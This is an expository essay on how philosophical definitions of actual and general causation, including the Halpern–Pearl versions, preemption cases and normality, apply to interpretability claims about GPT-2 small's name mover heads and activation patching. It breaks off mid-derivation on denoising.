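# Actual and General Causation in Claims about Neural Network Mechanisms

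## How does causing one output differ from performing a function?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to find out which parts of a trained neural network produce a behaviour, such as finishing a sentence, and how. Most of their claims are causal. Some are about a single event, in which a certain part of the network caused a certain output on a certain input. Others are about the job a part does across many inputs. Philosophers have long made this distinction between actual or singular causation, where one event causes another, and general causation, where one kind of thing causes another kind.

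Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the language model GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". Someone might claim that attention head 9.9, a part of the model that carries information from earlier words to later ones, caused this output. Someone might also claim that head 9.9 generally moves names to the output. Neither claim implies the other. The head could have caused the output because of some peculiarity of this sentence, without moving names in other sentences. It could also generally move names but have made no difference here, because other parts of the network would have supplied "Mary" anyway.

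### The name task

The sentence about Mary and John is an old example by the field's standards. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used sentences like it to work out how GPT-2 small picks the right name, a task they called indirect object identification. (Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink.) GPT-2 small was already orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models of 2022, but researchers still use the task on newer models. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) covers the same kind of sentence in LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, as well as in three sizes of GPT-2.

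Each of GPT-2 small's twelve layers has twelve attention heads and an MLP block, which is a small feed-forward network. Researchers count layers and heads from zero, so head 9.9 is the tenth head of the tenth layer. A component is a part of the model whose output an experimenter can read and overwrite, such as a head, an MLP block or a single neuron. A component's activation is the set of numbers it outputs on a given input. Heads and MLP blocks add their activations to a running total, which the model finally converts into a score, called a logit, for each word in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable word.

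Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference. For a prompt x,

m(x) = logit of the right name − logit of the wrong name.

The ratio of two words' probabilities is e raised to the difference of their logits. A logit difference of 0 therefore means the two words are equally probable, and one of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model's average difference was 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which Wang and colleagues generated by putting random names, places and objects into 15 templates. The model favoured the right name in 99.3% of them. The measure ignores words other than the two names, though. The right name had a probability of only 49% on average, and those other words took most of the rest.

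Their explanation involves 26 attention heads in seven groups. A set of components like this, with the connections between them, is a circuit. Roughly, some heads register that "John" occurs twice. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 pass this on, so that later heads attend less to "John". Then the "name mover" heads, which are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. (The circuit also has backup heads, which do the copying when an experimenter knocks the name movers out.)

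The label "name mover" rests on several measurements. For each head, Wang and colleagues replaced its direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a matching sentence that had three unrelated names. Doing this to head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply reduced the average logit difference. On average, the name movers put 0.59 of their attention on the right name. Wang and colleagues also computed what each head would write if it attended entirely to one given name. For the name movers, that name was among the five top-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. These are all facts about many sentences rather than about the sentence with Mary and John in particular, although it would be natural to cite them in explaining it.

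### Activation patching

Swapping in a contribution from another sentence is a variant of activation patching, a standard causal experiment on networks. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, lay out the ordinary version as a recipe. For head 9.9 it goes like this:

1. Pick a clean prompt, whose output the experimenter wants to explain, and a contrast prompt that differs from it in some chosen respect. Let the clean prompt be the sentence above, and let the contrast prompt be the same sentence with "Mary gave" in place of "John gave", so that the right answer becomes "John".
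2. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John".
3. Run the model on the contrast prompt and save head 9.9's activation.
4. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite head 9.9's activation with the saved one. Everything after the head computes as usual from the altered total. This is the patched run.
5. Compare the logit difference in the patched run with the one in the clean run.

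Two prompts and three runs are enough to test whether an activation affects one output. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts activation-patching tools for non-experts, gives the example of copying an activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" to see whether the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clean run gives a logit difference of 3.5, the contrast run −3.5 and the patched run 1.5. Then the patch has removed 2 of the 7 units that separate the two prompts. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write the quantity for one prompt in this form:

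effect on x = m(x) − m(x with do(H = h′)).

H is the component's activation, h′ is the replacement value, and "do" marks a value that the experimenter imposes. The result is called an indirect effect because it measures how much of the prompt's influence on the output passes through that component.

The recipe above is called noising. It puts a contrast activation into the clean run to find which replacements break the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean activation into the contrast run to find which replacements restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two methods are not symmetric and can pick out different components. Ablation doesn't require a contrast prompt, because the experimenter replaces the activation with zero or with its mean over some set of inputs.

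Patching can only find components whose activations differ between the clean prompt and the contrast prompt. If the contrast prompt replaces "John gave" with "Mary gave", both prompts are still in English and still need a name at the end, so patching components that track only those features does nothing. A contrast prompt with three unrelated names removes more, because no name occurs twice and there is no longer a right answer. The same head on the same clean prompt can therefore show a large effect against one contrast prompt and a small effect against another.

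One patch on one clean prompt yields one number. Researchers usually repeat the experiment over many prompts and report the mean, which is the average effect. Because the procedure is the same either way, it is easy to lose track of which kind of claim a result supports.

### Tokens, types, events and variables

Philosophers distinguish token causation, which relates particular events, from type causation, which relates kinds of events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) opens with an example of each: "The drought caused the famine" is a token claim, and "Drowsy driving causes crashes" is a type claim. ("Token" here does not mean the pieces of text that a language model reads.) Type claims tend to help with prediction, and token claims with explanation and blame. The explainer *Type and Token Causality* makes this point by contrasting "smoking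 causes cancer" with the claim that one man's thirty years of smoking caused his tumour. Similarly, an engineer needs a token-level claim to explain why a network gave one bad answer, but a type-level claim to predict what it will do with new inputs.

Independently of the previous distinction, a claim can relate either events, such as a crash, or variables, which are quantities or questions with different possible values. "How much I water my plant influences how tall it grows" is about variables, because it relates height to watering without specifying a particular amount of water or a particular height. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves "causation" for events and uses "influence" for variables. Together, the two distinctions give four sorts of claim, each of which has a counterpart for head 9.9.

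| | One particular case (token) | In general (type) |
|---|---|---|
| **Events** | *Token causation.* The drought caused the famine. / Head 9.9's copying "Mary" on this prompt caused the model to rank "Mary" above "John". | *Type causation.* Drowsy driving causes crashes. / Replacing head 9.9's contribution with one from a sentence of unrelated names causes the right name's lead to shrink. |
| **Variables** | *Token influence.* How much I water my plant influences how tall it grows. / What head 9.9's activation is on this prompt influences how far "Mary" leads "John" on it. | *Type influence.* How much novocaine a patient receives affects how much pain they feel. / Which name head 9.9 attends to influences which name the model favours, on prompts of this form. |

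Claims of token influence are fairly easy to establish, because they require only that some other activation in the same place would have changed the lead. Token causation is more demanding, because it ties the head's actual activation to the model's actual answer. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl have proposed exact conditions for token causation.

Function claims, such as "head 9.9 moves names to the output", belong in the cell for type influence. They relate variables, since the name that comes out depends on the name the head attends to. If it attends to "Mary", then "Mary" comes out, and if it attends to "Kelly", then "Kelly" does. They are type-level because they are meant to hold across a range of prompts. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) similarly defines a causal mechanism as a function that turns some of a model's variables into others.

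A function claim is much stronger than a claim of influence, because it must also state which output goes with which input, and over what prompts. On the philosopher James Woodward's definition, X directly influences Y if some possible intervention on X changes Y while everything else stays fixed. A head that changed the logits in no particular pattern would meet that definition, but nobody would call it a name mover.

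### A network as a causal model

Halpern and Pearl state their definition in terms of causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each variable the model explains. The remaining variables get their values from outside the model, and a context is an assignment of those values. If the equations contain no loops, the context determines the value of every variable in the model.

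Neural networks fit this without any forcing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, set out the match for language models: the input supplies the outside values, and the activations and outputs are the variables with equations. The equations themselves come from the weights, the biases and the fixed nonlinear functions between layers, a mapping that *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) covers for plain feed-forward networks. For head 9.9 the whole network shrinks to three lines:

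A := a(x)

H := h(A)

Y := y(A, H)

Here x is the prompt, A is the activations of every component that does not depend on head 9.9, H is the head's activation, and Y is the logit difference. The function y includes all the later layers. The sign := means that the right-hand side determines the left-hand side and not the reverse. Running the clean prompt means computing Y from x. Patching replaces the middle line with H := h′, where h′ is the value that H takes on the contrast prompt. The output becomes y(a(x), h′), with A still at its clean value.

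In most sciences a causal model is a guess about the world and may be a bad one. Halpern has written, "I am not sure that there are any “right” models". A neural network's equations, however, are the program that produces its output, so Mueller and colleagues say the computation graph is by definition the full causal graph. Causal modellers also usually assume that one equation can be changed without changing the others, and philosophers dispute whether ordinary systems behave like that. In a network the assumption holds by construction, since overwriting one activation leaves the code for every other component unchanged. Experimenters still have to choose their variables (a whole head, a head at one word, a single neuron), and the choice affects what they find. McGrath and colleagues add that, although networks are causal models of their own computation, whether they learn causal models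 of the world their training data describes is a separate, open question.

A token-level claim is about a model's equations in one context, such as a network with fixed weights processing a particular prompt. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) calls this pair of equations and context a causal setting, and *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) applies Halpern's 2015 definition of an actual cause to such pairs. A type-level claim is about the same equations over a range of contexts. An average effect also requires a probability for each context, which the researcher must supply because the weights do not determine it. Wang and colleagues' probabilities came from their 15 templates, and a different set of templates could have given a different average for the same network.

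The function claim "Head 9.9 copies the name it attends to" is about the middle of the three equations, H := h(A), which patching removes. The patched run shows how the later layers respond when H changes, but it shows very little about how H depends on A beyond the head's values on the two prompts. This is presumably why Wang and colleagues also computed what the head would write for each name.

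The causes at work on a particular prompt can also vary while the function stays the same. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt in GPT-2 small and found that head 9.9 receives quite different signals depending on the order of the names. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the recipient is the second name, and the signal that leads the head to "Kelly" marks the second item of a pair. When the recipient comes first, as Mary does in another prompt, the head relies on looser cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues treat them as only suggestive, but the signals differ whether or not the descriptions are accurate. The reason head 9.9 attended to the right name is therefore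 different for Kelly and Mary, even though the head does the same job in both sentences.

### "Responsible for"

Researchers rarely specify which of these claims they are making. Wang and colleagues define a circuit as the part of a model "responsible for" some behaviour. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes the name mover heads as "responsible for getting the right answer". Applied to head 9.9, the phrase could mean that the head's activation caused the output "Mary" on one prompt, that patching the head lowers the right name's lead on average, or that the head's function is to copy the recipient's name.

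These readings differ when the model makes a mistake. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), GPT-2 small favoured the wrong name on 640 of 60,000 prompts. Head 9.9 could not have caused a right answer on those prompts, so the token-level reading does not apply to them. The average hardly changes, because the errors are only about 1% of the total. The function claim may still hold. If head 9.9 attended to the wrong name, "John", on one of those prompts and copied it, then it was working as a name mover should while helping to cause the error.

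Verbs and their tenses can also blur the difference between causing one output and performing a function. "Head 9.9 moved 'Mary' to the output" describes one run, while "head 9.9 moves names" describes a function. "Head 9.9 moves the name to the output" could mean either, and a reader who sees it under a diagram of a single prompt cannot tell which. "Patching head 9.9 breaks the behaviour" is also ambiguous, since it may describe one patched run or the mean of ten thousand.

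In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often claims are worded more strongly than the evidence supports. They took 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and had a language model grade each one twice, once for what the method could establish and once for what the wording asserted. The grades follow Pearl's ladder of causation, which rises from association to intervention to counterfactual. Their scheme classes activation patching as intervention, and "is responsible for", "performs" and "computes" as counterfactual claims. The wording was graded higher than the method in 53.5% of the claims, or 47.0% after they excluded cases where the mismatch came only from a conventional verb or from "the" in "the circuit". These figures are uncertain because seven models that graded the same claims agreed only moderately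 about the wording (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and the checks against the original papers covered only 43 claims. Joshi and colleagues warn against reading the numbers as a verdict on the findings.

Another problem with using the ladder for this purpose is that its top rung mixes the token level with the type level. Joshi and colleagues' coding scheme puts both the method "For THIS prompt, had activation been x" and the wording "this head DOES X" there. A paper that ran a careful counterfactual test on one sentence and concluded that the head performs a function would therefore get a gap score of zero, because its claim and evidence are on the same rung, even though the claim extends from one prompt to all of them. Joshi and colleagues note elsewhere that a counterfactual for one prompt does not by itself carry over to other inputs, and their checklist for authors has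 a line for the scope of each claim.

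## What makes something the actual cause of a single event?

The simplest way to test a token-level claim is to ask whether the effect would have happened without the cause. Lawyers call this the but-for test. If a car would not have crashed but for its faulty brakes, they were a cause of the crash. Most definitions of actual causation since the philosopher David Lewis's work in 1973 have relied on counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different.

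The but-for test misses some causes. Halpern (2015) gives a well-known example in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so her throw fails the test. Yet almost everyone thinks that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter and that Billy's did not. Philosophers call this preemption, because Suzy's throw caused an effect that a backup would otherwise have caused.

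The story needs five variables, each of which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. ST is whether Suzy throws, and BT is whether Billy throws. SH is whether Suzy's rock hits the bottle, BH is whether Billy's rock hits it while it is still intact, and BS is whether the bottle shatters. The equations are:

SH := ST

BH := BT and not SH

BS := SH or BH

The context fixes ST and BT, and everything else follows.

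| Who throws | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both (what happened) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only Billy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only Suzy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only Suzy or only Billy had thrown, the bottle would still have shattered (BS = 1), so the but-for test treats them alike. But Suzy's rock hit the bottle (SH = 1) and Billy's did not (BH = 0), and a better definition has to use this difference.

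### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl published their definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern revised it again in 2015. Each version has three conditions. Let M be a causal model, u a context, and φ the effect. X is a variable, or a set of variables, whose actual value is x. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ in M and u if:

- AC1: X = x and φ both actually happen.
- AC2: φ depends on X under some permitted contingency.
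- AC3: X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC1 excludes throws that never happened. AC3 excludes causes with unnecessary parts. Without AC3, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

The versions differ only in AC2, particularly in which contingencies they permit. A contingency is a set of other variables, W, together with the values imposed on them while testing X. The notation [X ← x′, W ← w] means that X takes a different value x′ and the variables in W take the values w, while every other variable follows its equation.

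In the 2001 version, one first divides the model's variables into W and the rest, Z, with X in Z. The values w can be anything, including values that the variables did not actually have. AC2 then has two parts:

(a) φ is false in [X ← x′, W ← w].

(b) φ is true in [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z] for every subset Z′ of Z, where z stands for actual values.

Part (a) is the but-for test under a contingency. For Suzy, let W be BT and set it to 0. The bottle then shatters if Suzy throws and stays whole if she doesn't. Billy's throw also passes (a) if we set ST to 0, which is why the definition needs part (b). Keep ST at 0 and BT at 1, and restore BH to its actual value, 0. Neither rock hits, so the bottle does not shatter even though Billy threw, and his throw fails (b). His throw also fails the definition under every other way of dividing up the variables. Suzy's throw passes because the bottle still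 shatters when any of the variables are restored to their actual values.

Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case in which the 2001 version goes wrong. A prisoner dies if one man loads a second man's gun and the second man fires it, or if a third man loads and fires his own gun:

D := (L and F) or T

In fact, the first man loads the gun (L = 1), the second doesn't fire it (F = 0), and the third shoots the prisoner (T = 1). Loading a gun that nobody fired should not be a cause of the death. The 2001 version counts it as one because it allows a contingency in which the second man fires and the third does not. In that contingency, the prisoner dies if the first man loads the gun and lives otherwise.

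The 2005 version strengthens part (b). The effect must still occur when only some of the variables in W take their imagined values and the others go back to normal:

(b) φ is true in [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z] for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z.

In the prisoner's case, if we set T to 0 but leave F alone, the second man does not fire. The prisoner then lives even with the gun loaded, so L = 1 is no longer a cause.

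The 2015 version drops imagined values altogether, except for the cause. The other variables can only stay at the values they actually had, which we can write as w*:

There is a set W and a value x′ such that φ is false in [X ← x′, W ← w*].

The 2015 version needs no part (b), because if X and some other variables keep their actual values, everything happens as it did and φ is true by AC1. It also handles the loaded gun example easily, because the third man's shot kills the prisoner whatever the first man does, and under this definition we can't suppose that the third man didn't fire. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) uses this version because it is the simplest to state and the easiest to work with.

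### Checking the 2015 version on the two throws

Both throws happened and the bottle shattered, so AC1 holds for each. For Suzy, let W be BH and keep it at its actual value of 0. Now set ST to 0:

SH = ST = 0

BH = 0 (kept at its actual value)

BS = SH or BH = 0

The bottle does not shatter, so AC2 holds. AC3 holds automatically because the cause is a single variable, so Suzy's throw is a cause. The witness, which reveals the dependence, is the set W = {BH} held at its actual value, together with the changed value ST = 0. In this situation Billy throws accurately and nothing gets in his way, yet his rock does not hit the bottle. No row of the table has that combination, so producing it requires an intervention on BH.

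Billy's throw is not a cause. If we set BT to 0, Suzy's throw still has its actual value of 1, so SH is 1 whether we compute it or hold it fixed, and BS is 1 for every choice of W. The two throws together are not a cause either, because Suzy's throw is enough by itself and AC3 requires a cause to be minimal.

### When the versions agree

Halpern proves that if a single variable's value is a but-for cause, it is a cause under all three versions. The proof takes W to be empty, so part (a) is the but-for test, and part (b) holds because restoring actual values changes nothing. The earlier versions can therefore differ from the but-for test only when that test fails.

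Jäger argues in *Counterfactual Dependence Is Not Sufficient for Causation* that but-for dependence is not always causation, because synchronic laws, which connect things at the same time, can make one thing depend on another that does not cause it. This seems to be less of a problem for a feed-forward network, where each equation computes a later activation from earlier ones.

The versions can disagree when several causes act at once. In Halpern's example, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. Which company caused their deaths depends on how much pollutant it takes to kill them.

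| Amount that kills the fish | 2001 and 2005 versions | 2015 version |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | A and B are each causes | A and B are each causes |
| 80 kg | A is a cause. B is too, if A could have dumped between 21 and 79 kg | Only A is a cause |
| 50 kg | A and B are each causes | A and B together are one cause, and each is only part of it |

At 50 kilograms, either company alone would have killed the fish, so their deaths are overdetermined. Under the 2015 version, the two companies are then a joint cause. Halpern says that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause in this sense. Anything that is part of a cause under the 2015 version is also a cause under both older versions.

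The attention heads in a language model resemble the companies, because each adds its activation to a running total that determines which word the model predicts. The 80-kilogram case is the troubling one for the older versions, because whether B counts as a cause depends on amounts that A never dumped. An activation could have taken an enormous range of values, so under the older versions a component that pushed only slightly towards the right word could count as a cause because some hypothetical values of the others would have made its push decisive. Under the 2015 version the others keep their actual values, and a slight push usually isn't enough.

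### Relative to a model and a context

All of these verdicts depend on the model. A model of the rock story with only three variables and the equation BS := ST or BT gives the right value of BS in all four contexts, but Suzy and Billy play identical roles in it. Each throw is a cause under the 2001 and 2005 versions, while under the 2015 version only the two throws together are a cause. The model needed SH and BH for Suzy's throw alone to count as the cause. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, accepts that the choice of variables is partly subjective.

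Lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned the forest down. With the equation "fire := lightning or match", the 2015 version makes the lightning only part of a cause. Suppose the model also has three variables for how the fire started: by lightning alone, by the match alone, or by both. If "lightning alone" and "match alone" are held at their actual value of 0 and the lightning is removed, "both" also becomes 0 and there is no fire. The lightning is now a cause in its own right, and so is the match. If only the "match alone" variable is added, the lightning is a cause and the match is not part of one. Halpern regards this dependence on the choice of variables as a virtue, since the choice reflects what the modeller wants to know about the fire.

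Recoding the variables can even turn an unrelated variable into a cause. Suppose that A determines B, that D has no effect on B, and that all three are 1. The philosopher Ned Hall replaced A with a variable X that is 1 when A and D are equal and 0 otherwise. No information is lost, because X and D together determine A, but the equation for B now mentions D: B is 1 if X and D are equal. If X stays at 1 and D changes to 0, B becomes 0, so D = 1 is now a cause of B = 1. Hall calls this result plainly silly. Halpern replies that it is right for a different story, in which a pollster knows D and learns only whether A and D agree. Researchers who describe a layer by directions that combine many neurons, instead of by individual neurons, are also recoding variables, and they can't assume that the causes they find under one description will be causes under the other.

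The context also matters. If only Billy throws, his throw is a but-for cause of the shattering, even though the equations are the same.

### The boulder and the hiker

The main objection to the approach is that people can judge two stories differently even when the stories have the same equations and values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Hall's version. In the first story, Suzy and Billy both have a grievance against a neighbour. Billy tells Suzy that he will throw a rock at the neighbour's window, so she stays at home. He throws, and the window shatters. This is early preemption, because the backup drops out before the effect happens. The bottle case is late preemption, because Billy's rock was still a threat until Suzy's hit. In the second story, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, jumps aside and survives. Hall calls this structure a short circuit, because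 the boulder both creates a danger and removes it.

Both stories fit these equations:

A := B and not C

D := C

E := A or D

| Variable and actual value | The window | The hiker |
|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | Billy has a grievance | The boulder comes loose |
| D = 1 | Billy throws a rock | The hiker jumps aside |
| B = 1 | Suzy has a grievance | No other boulder is loose |
| A = 0 | Suzy does not throw | The hiker's path is not clear |
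| E = 1 | The window shatters | The hiker survives |

In neither story is C = 1 a but-for cause, because if C were 0, A would be 1 and E would still be 1. The 2015 version counts C = 1 as a cause in both stories, because if A is held at 0 and C is set to 0, then D is 0 and so is E. It therefore implies that Billy's grievance caused the window to shatter, which seems right, and that the boulder's coming loose caused the hiker to survive, which seems wrong. The older versions give the same answers. Any definition that uses only the equations and the values must give the same answer for both stories.

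The same structure could occur in a network if one head raised the score of the wrong name and also triggered a later head that lowered it again. If an experimenter switches off the first head but keeps its contribution to the wrong name's score, the later head stays inactive and the network outputs the wrong name. Under the 2015 version, the first head would therefore be a cause of the right answer, even though it only raised the wrong name's score and triggered the correction.

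### Normality

The usual reply is to add information about what is normal. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock rank possible worlds by how normal they are, where a world is a complete assignment of values to the model's variables. A witness counts only if its world is at least as normal as the actual one. In the hiker's witness, no boulder has come loose and the hiker has not jumped, yet the path is still not clear. That world is very abnormal, so the boulder is not a cause. In the window's witness, Billy has no grievance, and Suzy has one but does not throw. People often have grievances without throwing rocks, so that world is normal enough and Billy's grievance remains a cause.

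Halpern uses the same argument for a bodyguard who puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. Under all three versions, the antidote is a cause of survival, since the victim would die if there were poison and no antidote. But the assassin would not have poisoned the coffee without the antidote, so Halpern discards that witness as abnormal.

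Philosophers had long used normality to explain why people blame a dropped match for a fire and not the oxygen in the air. On the traditional view both are causes, and people just mention the unusual one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why that view does not help with the hiker. People who deny that the boulder is a cause do not regard it as a background condition either, because they think it had nothing to do with the hiker's survival. To explain their judgment, normality would have to be part of what makes something a cause. The philosophers Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer argued in 2017 that careful choice of models makes this unnecessary.

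A more damaging criticism is that normality undermines the example the definition handled best. Rosenberg and Glymour, in *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's 2016 book of the same name, point out that the witness for Suzy's throw is itself an abnormal world, in which Billy throws accurately, nothing gets in the way, and he misses. If that world is less normal than the actual one, Suzy's throw is not a cause by itself. Halpern sees the problem but says that the world does not seem so abnormal after all. Rosenberg and Glymour compare this to arguing, "I need it to be the case that p; therefore, p".

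Rosenberg and Glymour also examine the book's other ways of using normality. One ranks candidate causes by how normal their best witnesses are. This helps with the case of a gardener whose watering keeps her plants alive, because the first rule excluded her watering merely for being what she normally does. But in the bottle case, the most normal witness is a world in which neither child throws, so this ranking makes both throws together the cause. Another method counts the interventions needed to produce each witness and favours the witness that needs the fewest. Suzy's witness needs two, and so does the world in which neither child throws, so this method doesn't single out Suzy either. The method also penalises a witness for keeping variables at their actual values, which was the central idea of the 2015 version.

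The criticism seems largely right. Normality explains the hiker case only if a missing rock is acceptable in one story and a missing boulder is not in another, and the ranking of worlds gives no independent way to settle this. The problem would be worse for a network, because an activation can be abnormal only relative to its values on other inputs, whereas a person's action can also be abnormal because it breaks a promise or rule. Whether an activation caused one output would then depend on which other inputs the researcher chose.

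### Adding variables instead

Rosenberg and Glymour also object to the 2015 version without normality. A gang leader shoots an enemy, and an obedient henchman shoots at the same moment because the leader does. Either shot would have killed the enemy:

HS := GS

ED := GS or HS

GS is whether the leader shoots, HS is whether the henchman shoots, and ED is whether the enemy dies. If the leader had not shot, the henchman would not have shot either and the enemy would have lived, so the leader's shot is a but-for cause. If the henchman had not shot, the enemy would still have died, even with GS held at 1, so the henchman's shot is not a cause. It isn't part of a cause either, because the leader's shot is sufficient by itself and AC3 therefore excludes the henchman's. Rosenberg and Glymour call this result morally intolerable. The henchman's shot is a cause under the two older versions, which let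 us suppose that the leader does not shoot while the henchman does.

The verdict makes more sense for machines. If one component is stuck at 1 and forces a second to 1, an engineer should replace the first, and Rosenberg and Glymour agree that the 2015 version gets this case right. A later head that merely follows an earlier one would be in the henchman's position. Leaving it out may be fine for someone who wants to know where an error started, but not for someone who wants to know every part that contributed.

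The henchman's shot becomes a cause if we add variables for whether the enemy died from the leader's shot alone, from the henchman's alone, or from both, as in the forest fire. If we then hold "leader's alone" at 0 and remove the henchman's shot, the enemy survives. Rosenberg and Glymour do not discuss this change to the model.

Halpern's 2014 paper recommends this kind of repair for a series of counterexamples to the 2005 version. One of them, due to Brad Weslake, concerns a lamp with three switches, each of which can be at −1, 0 or 1. The lamp is on if at least two switches match. The first is at 1 and the other two are at −1, so the first switch should be irrelevant. The 2005 version still counts it as a cause, because the lamp would have depended on it if the second switch had been at 1. Halpern notes that a different rule gives the same results: the lamp is on if at least one position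 is unused. Under that rule the first switch does seem to matter, because setting it to 1 helps leave 0 unused. Adding variables such as "two switches are at −1" captures the first rule, while adding variables such as "no switch is at 0" captures the second. The 2005 version then agrees with intuition in both cases. The 2015 version gives the expected answer to Weslake's story without extra variables.

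Halpern points out that anyone who adds a variable to a causal model must be able to intervene on it. This can be a problem with a lamp, where "two switches are at −1" may not correspond to any physical part. It is easier in a network, where an experimenter can overwrite any intermediate activation. But the variable still has to correspond to something the network computes, and the network may not compute "the answer came from this head alone".

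Another worry is that modellers could get any verdict they like by adding enough variables. Halpern considers only additions that preserve the relations among the existing variables. Even then, if the model ignores normality, a verdict can switch between yes and no infinitely often as variables are added. Under suitable assumptions about normality, it can change from yes to no but never back. The stability of the verdicts therefore depends on the same ranking of worlds that caused trouble in the Suzy example.

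### Rival definitions

Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dynamic Causality* that the 2015 version of the definition gives counterintuitive results for some simple models, and they propose a replacement. Their definition agrees with the 2015 version on the widely discussed examples, gives what they regard as the intuitive causes in those simple models, and takes less computation to check.

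In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) starts instead by asking why anyone would want to know about actual causes. On this view, statements about actual causes are an efficient way to communicate and learn the structure of a causal model. If we aren't certain our model is right, we should also consider simpler models that leave out some of its connections. X = x is an actual cause of Y = y if Y might have been different without X = x in at least one of these simpler models.

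To simplify a model, one removes an arrow from one variable to another and lets the missing input take any value. The removal has to cut every route between those two variables. In the rock story one can remove the arrow from BH to BS, and the equation for BS becomes:

BS = 1 if SH = 1; otherwise BS may be 0 or 1

If Suzy had not thrown, the bottle might not have shattered, so her throw is a cause. The only other permitted removal is that of the arrow from BT to BH. Either removal disconnects Billy's throw from the bottle, and the shattering did not depend on his throw in the original model, so his throw is not a cause.

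Beckers's definition has the advantage of ignoring the route through Billy's rock, so nobody has to imagine an accurate throw that misses. It does not solve the problem of the hiker, because it too uses only the equations and the values. If the arrow from A to E is removed, the hiker might have died had the boulder not come loose, so the boulder is again a cause of survival. This is less of a problem for Beckers than for Halpern, since Beckers does not build the definition on intuitions about examples. But Beckers also defends it by saying that its verdicts are reasonable and almost always match those of an earlier definition, which Beckers recommended from among twelve new ones in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021).

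*Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) reviews four of the most prominent proposals for AC2, the 2001, 2005 and 2015 versions and Beckers's 2021 definition, and describes the search for a definition as ongoing. It also cites authors who think no single definition is correct. Halpern comes close to this view in the 2015 paper, where he concedes that nobody can prove a definition is the right one and that the best one can do is show it is useful.

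## What does patching one prompt show about that prompt?

An activation patch on a single prompt changes one of the network's equations and leaves the context alone. Halpern defines actual causation in terms of this kind of change, so a patch can settle a token-level claim. The claim it settles depends on whether the experimenter patched the clean run or the contrast run.

### Noising

Take the prompt about Mary and John as the context. Let the effect be that "Mary" outranks "John", which happens when the logit difference Y is above 0. The candidate cause is H = h, where H is head 9.9's activation and h is its value on this prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that replacing h with the contrast value h′ takes Y from 3.5 to −0.5. All three conditions of the definition then hold:

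- AC1: In the clean run, H = h and "Mary" outranks "John".
- AC2: Under [H ← h′], "Mary" no longer outranks "John".
- AC3: H is a single variable, so the cause has no smaller part.

No other variable had to be held fixed, so W is empty and H = h is a but-for cause. Halpern proved that a but-for cause is a cause under all three versions of the definition. The layers after the head respond normally to h′, as the definition requires of any variable outside W.

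One successful patch satisfies AC2, which requires only that some replacement value remove the effect. A failed patch shows much less, since another value might have worked, or a backup head might have supplied "Mary" instead. A successful patch shows that "Mary" outranked "John" because the head's activation was h rather than h′, and a different replacement could give a different result.

### Denoising

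Denoising puts the clean activation into the contrast run, so the context is now the contrast prompt. Suppose this is the sentence with "Mary gave", for which "John" outranks "Mary". The head's actual value there is h′, and the patch replaces it with h. If the patch makes "Mary" outrank "John", then H = h′ was a but-for cause of "John" outranking "Mary" in the contrast run. This does not establish that H = h caused "Mary" to outrank "John" in the clean run, which uses a different sentence.

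Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of which activations are necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising as a test of which are sufficient to restore it. "Sufficient" here means sufficient given everything already present in the contrast run, such as an English sentence that needs a name at the end.

Denoising does bear on the clean run under the 2001 and 2005 versions, which allow imagined values. Let x′ be the contrast prompt, and let W be all the components that do not depend on the head, set to their contrast values a(x′). Then:

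contrast run: y(a(x′), h′), where "Mary" does not win

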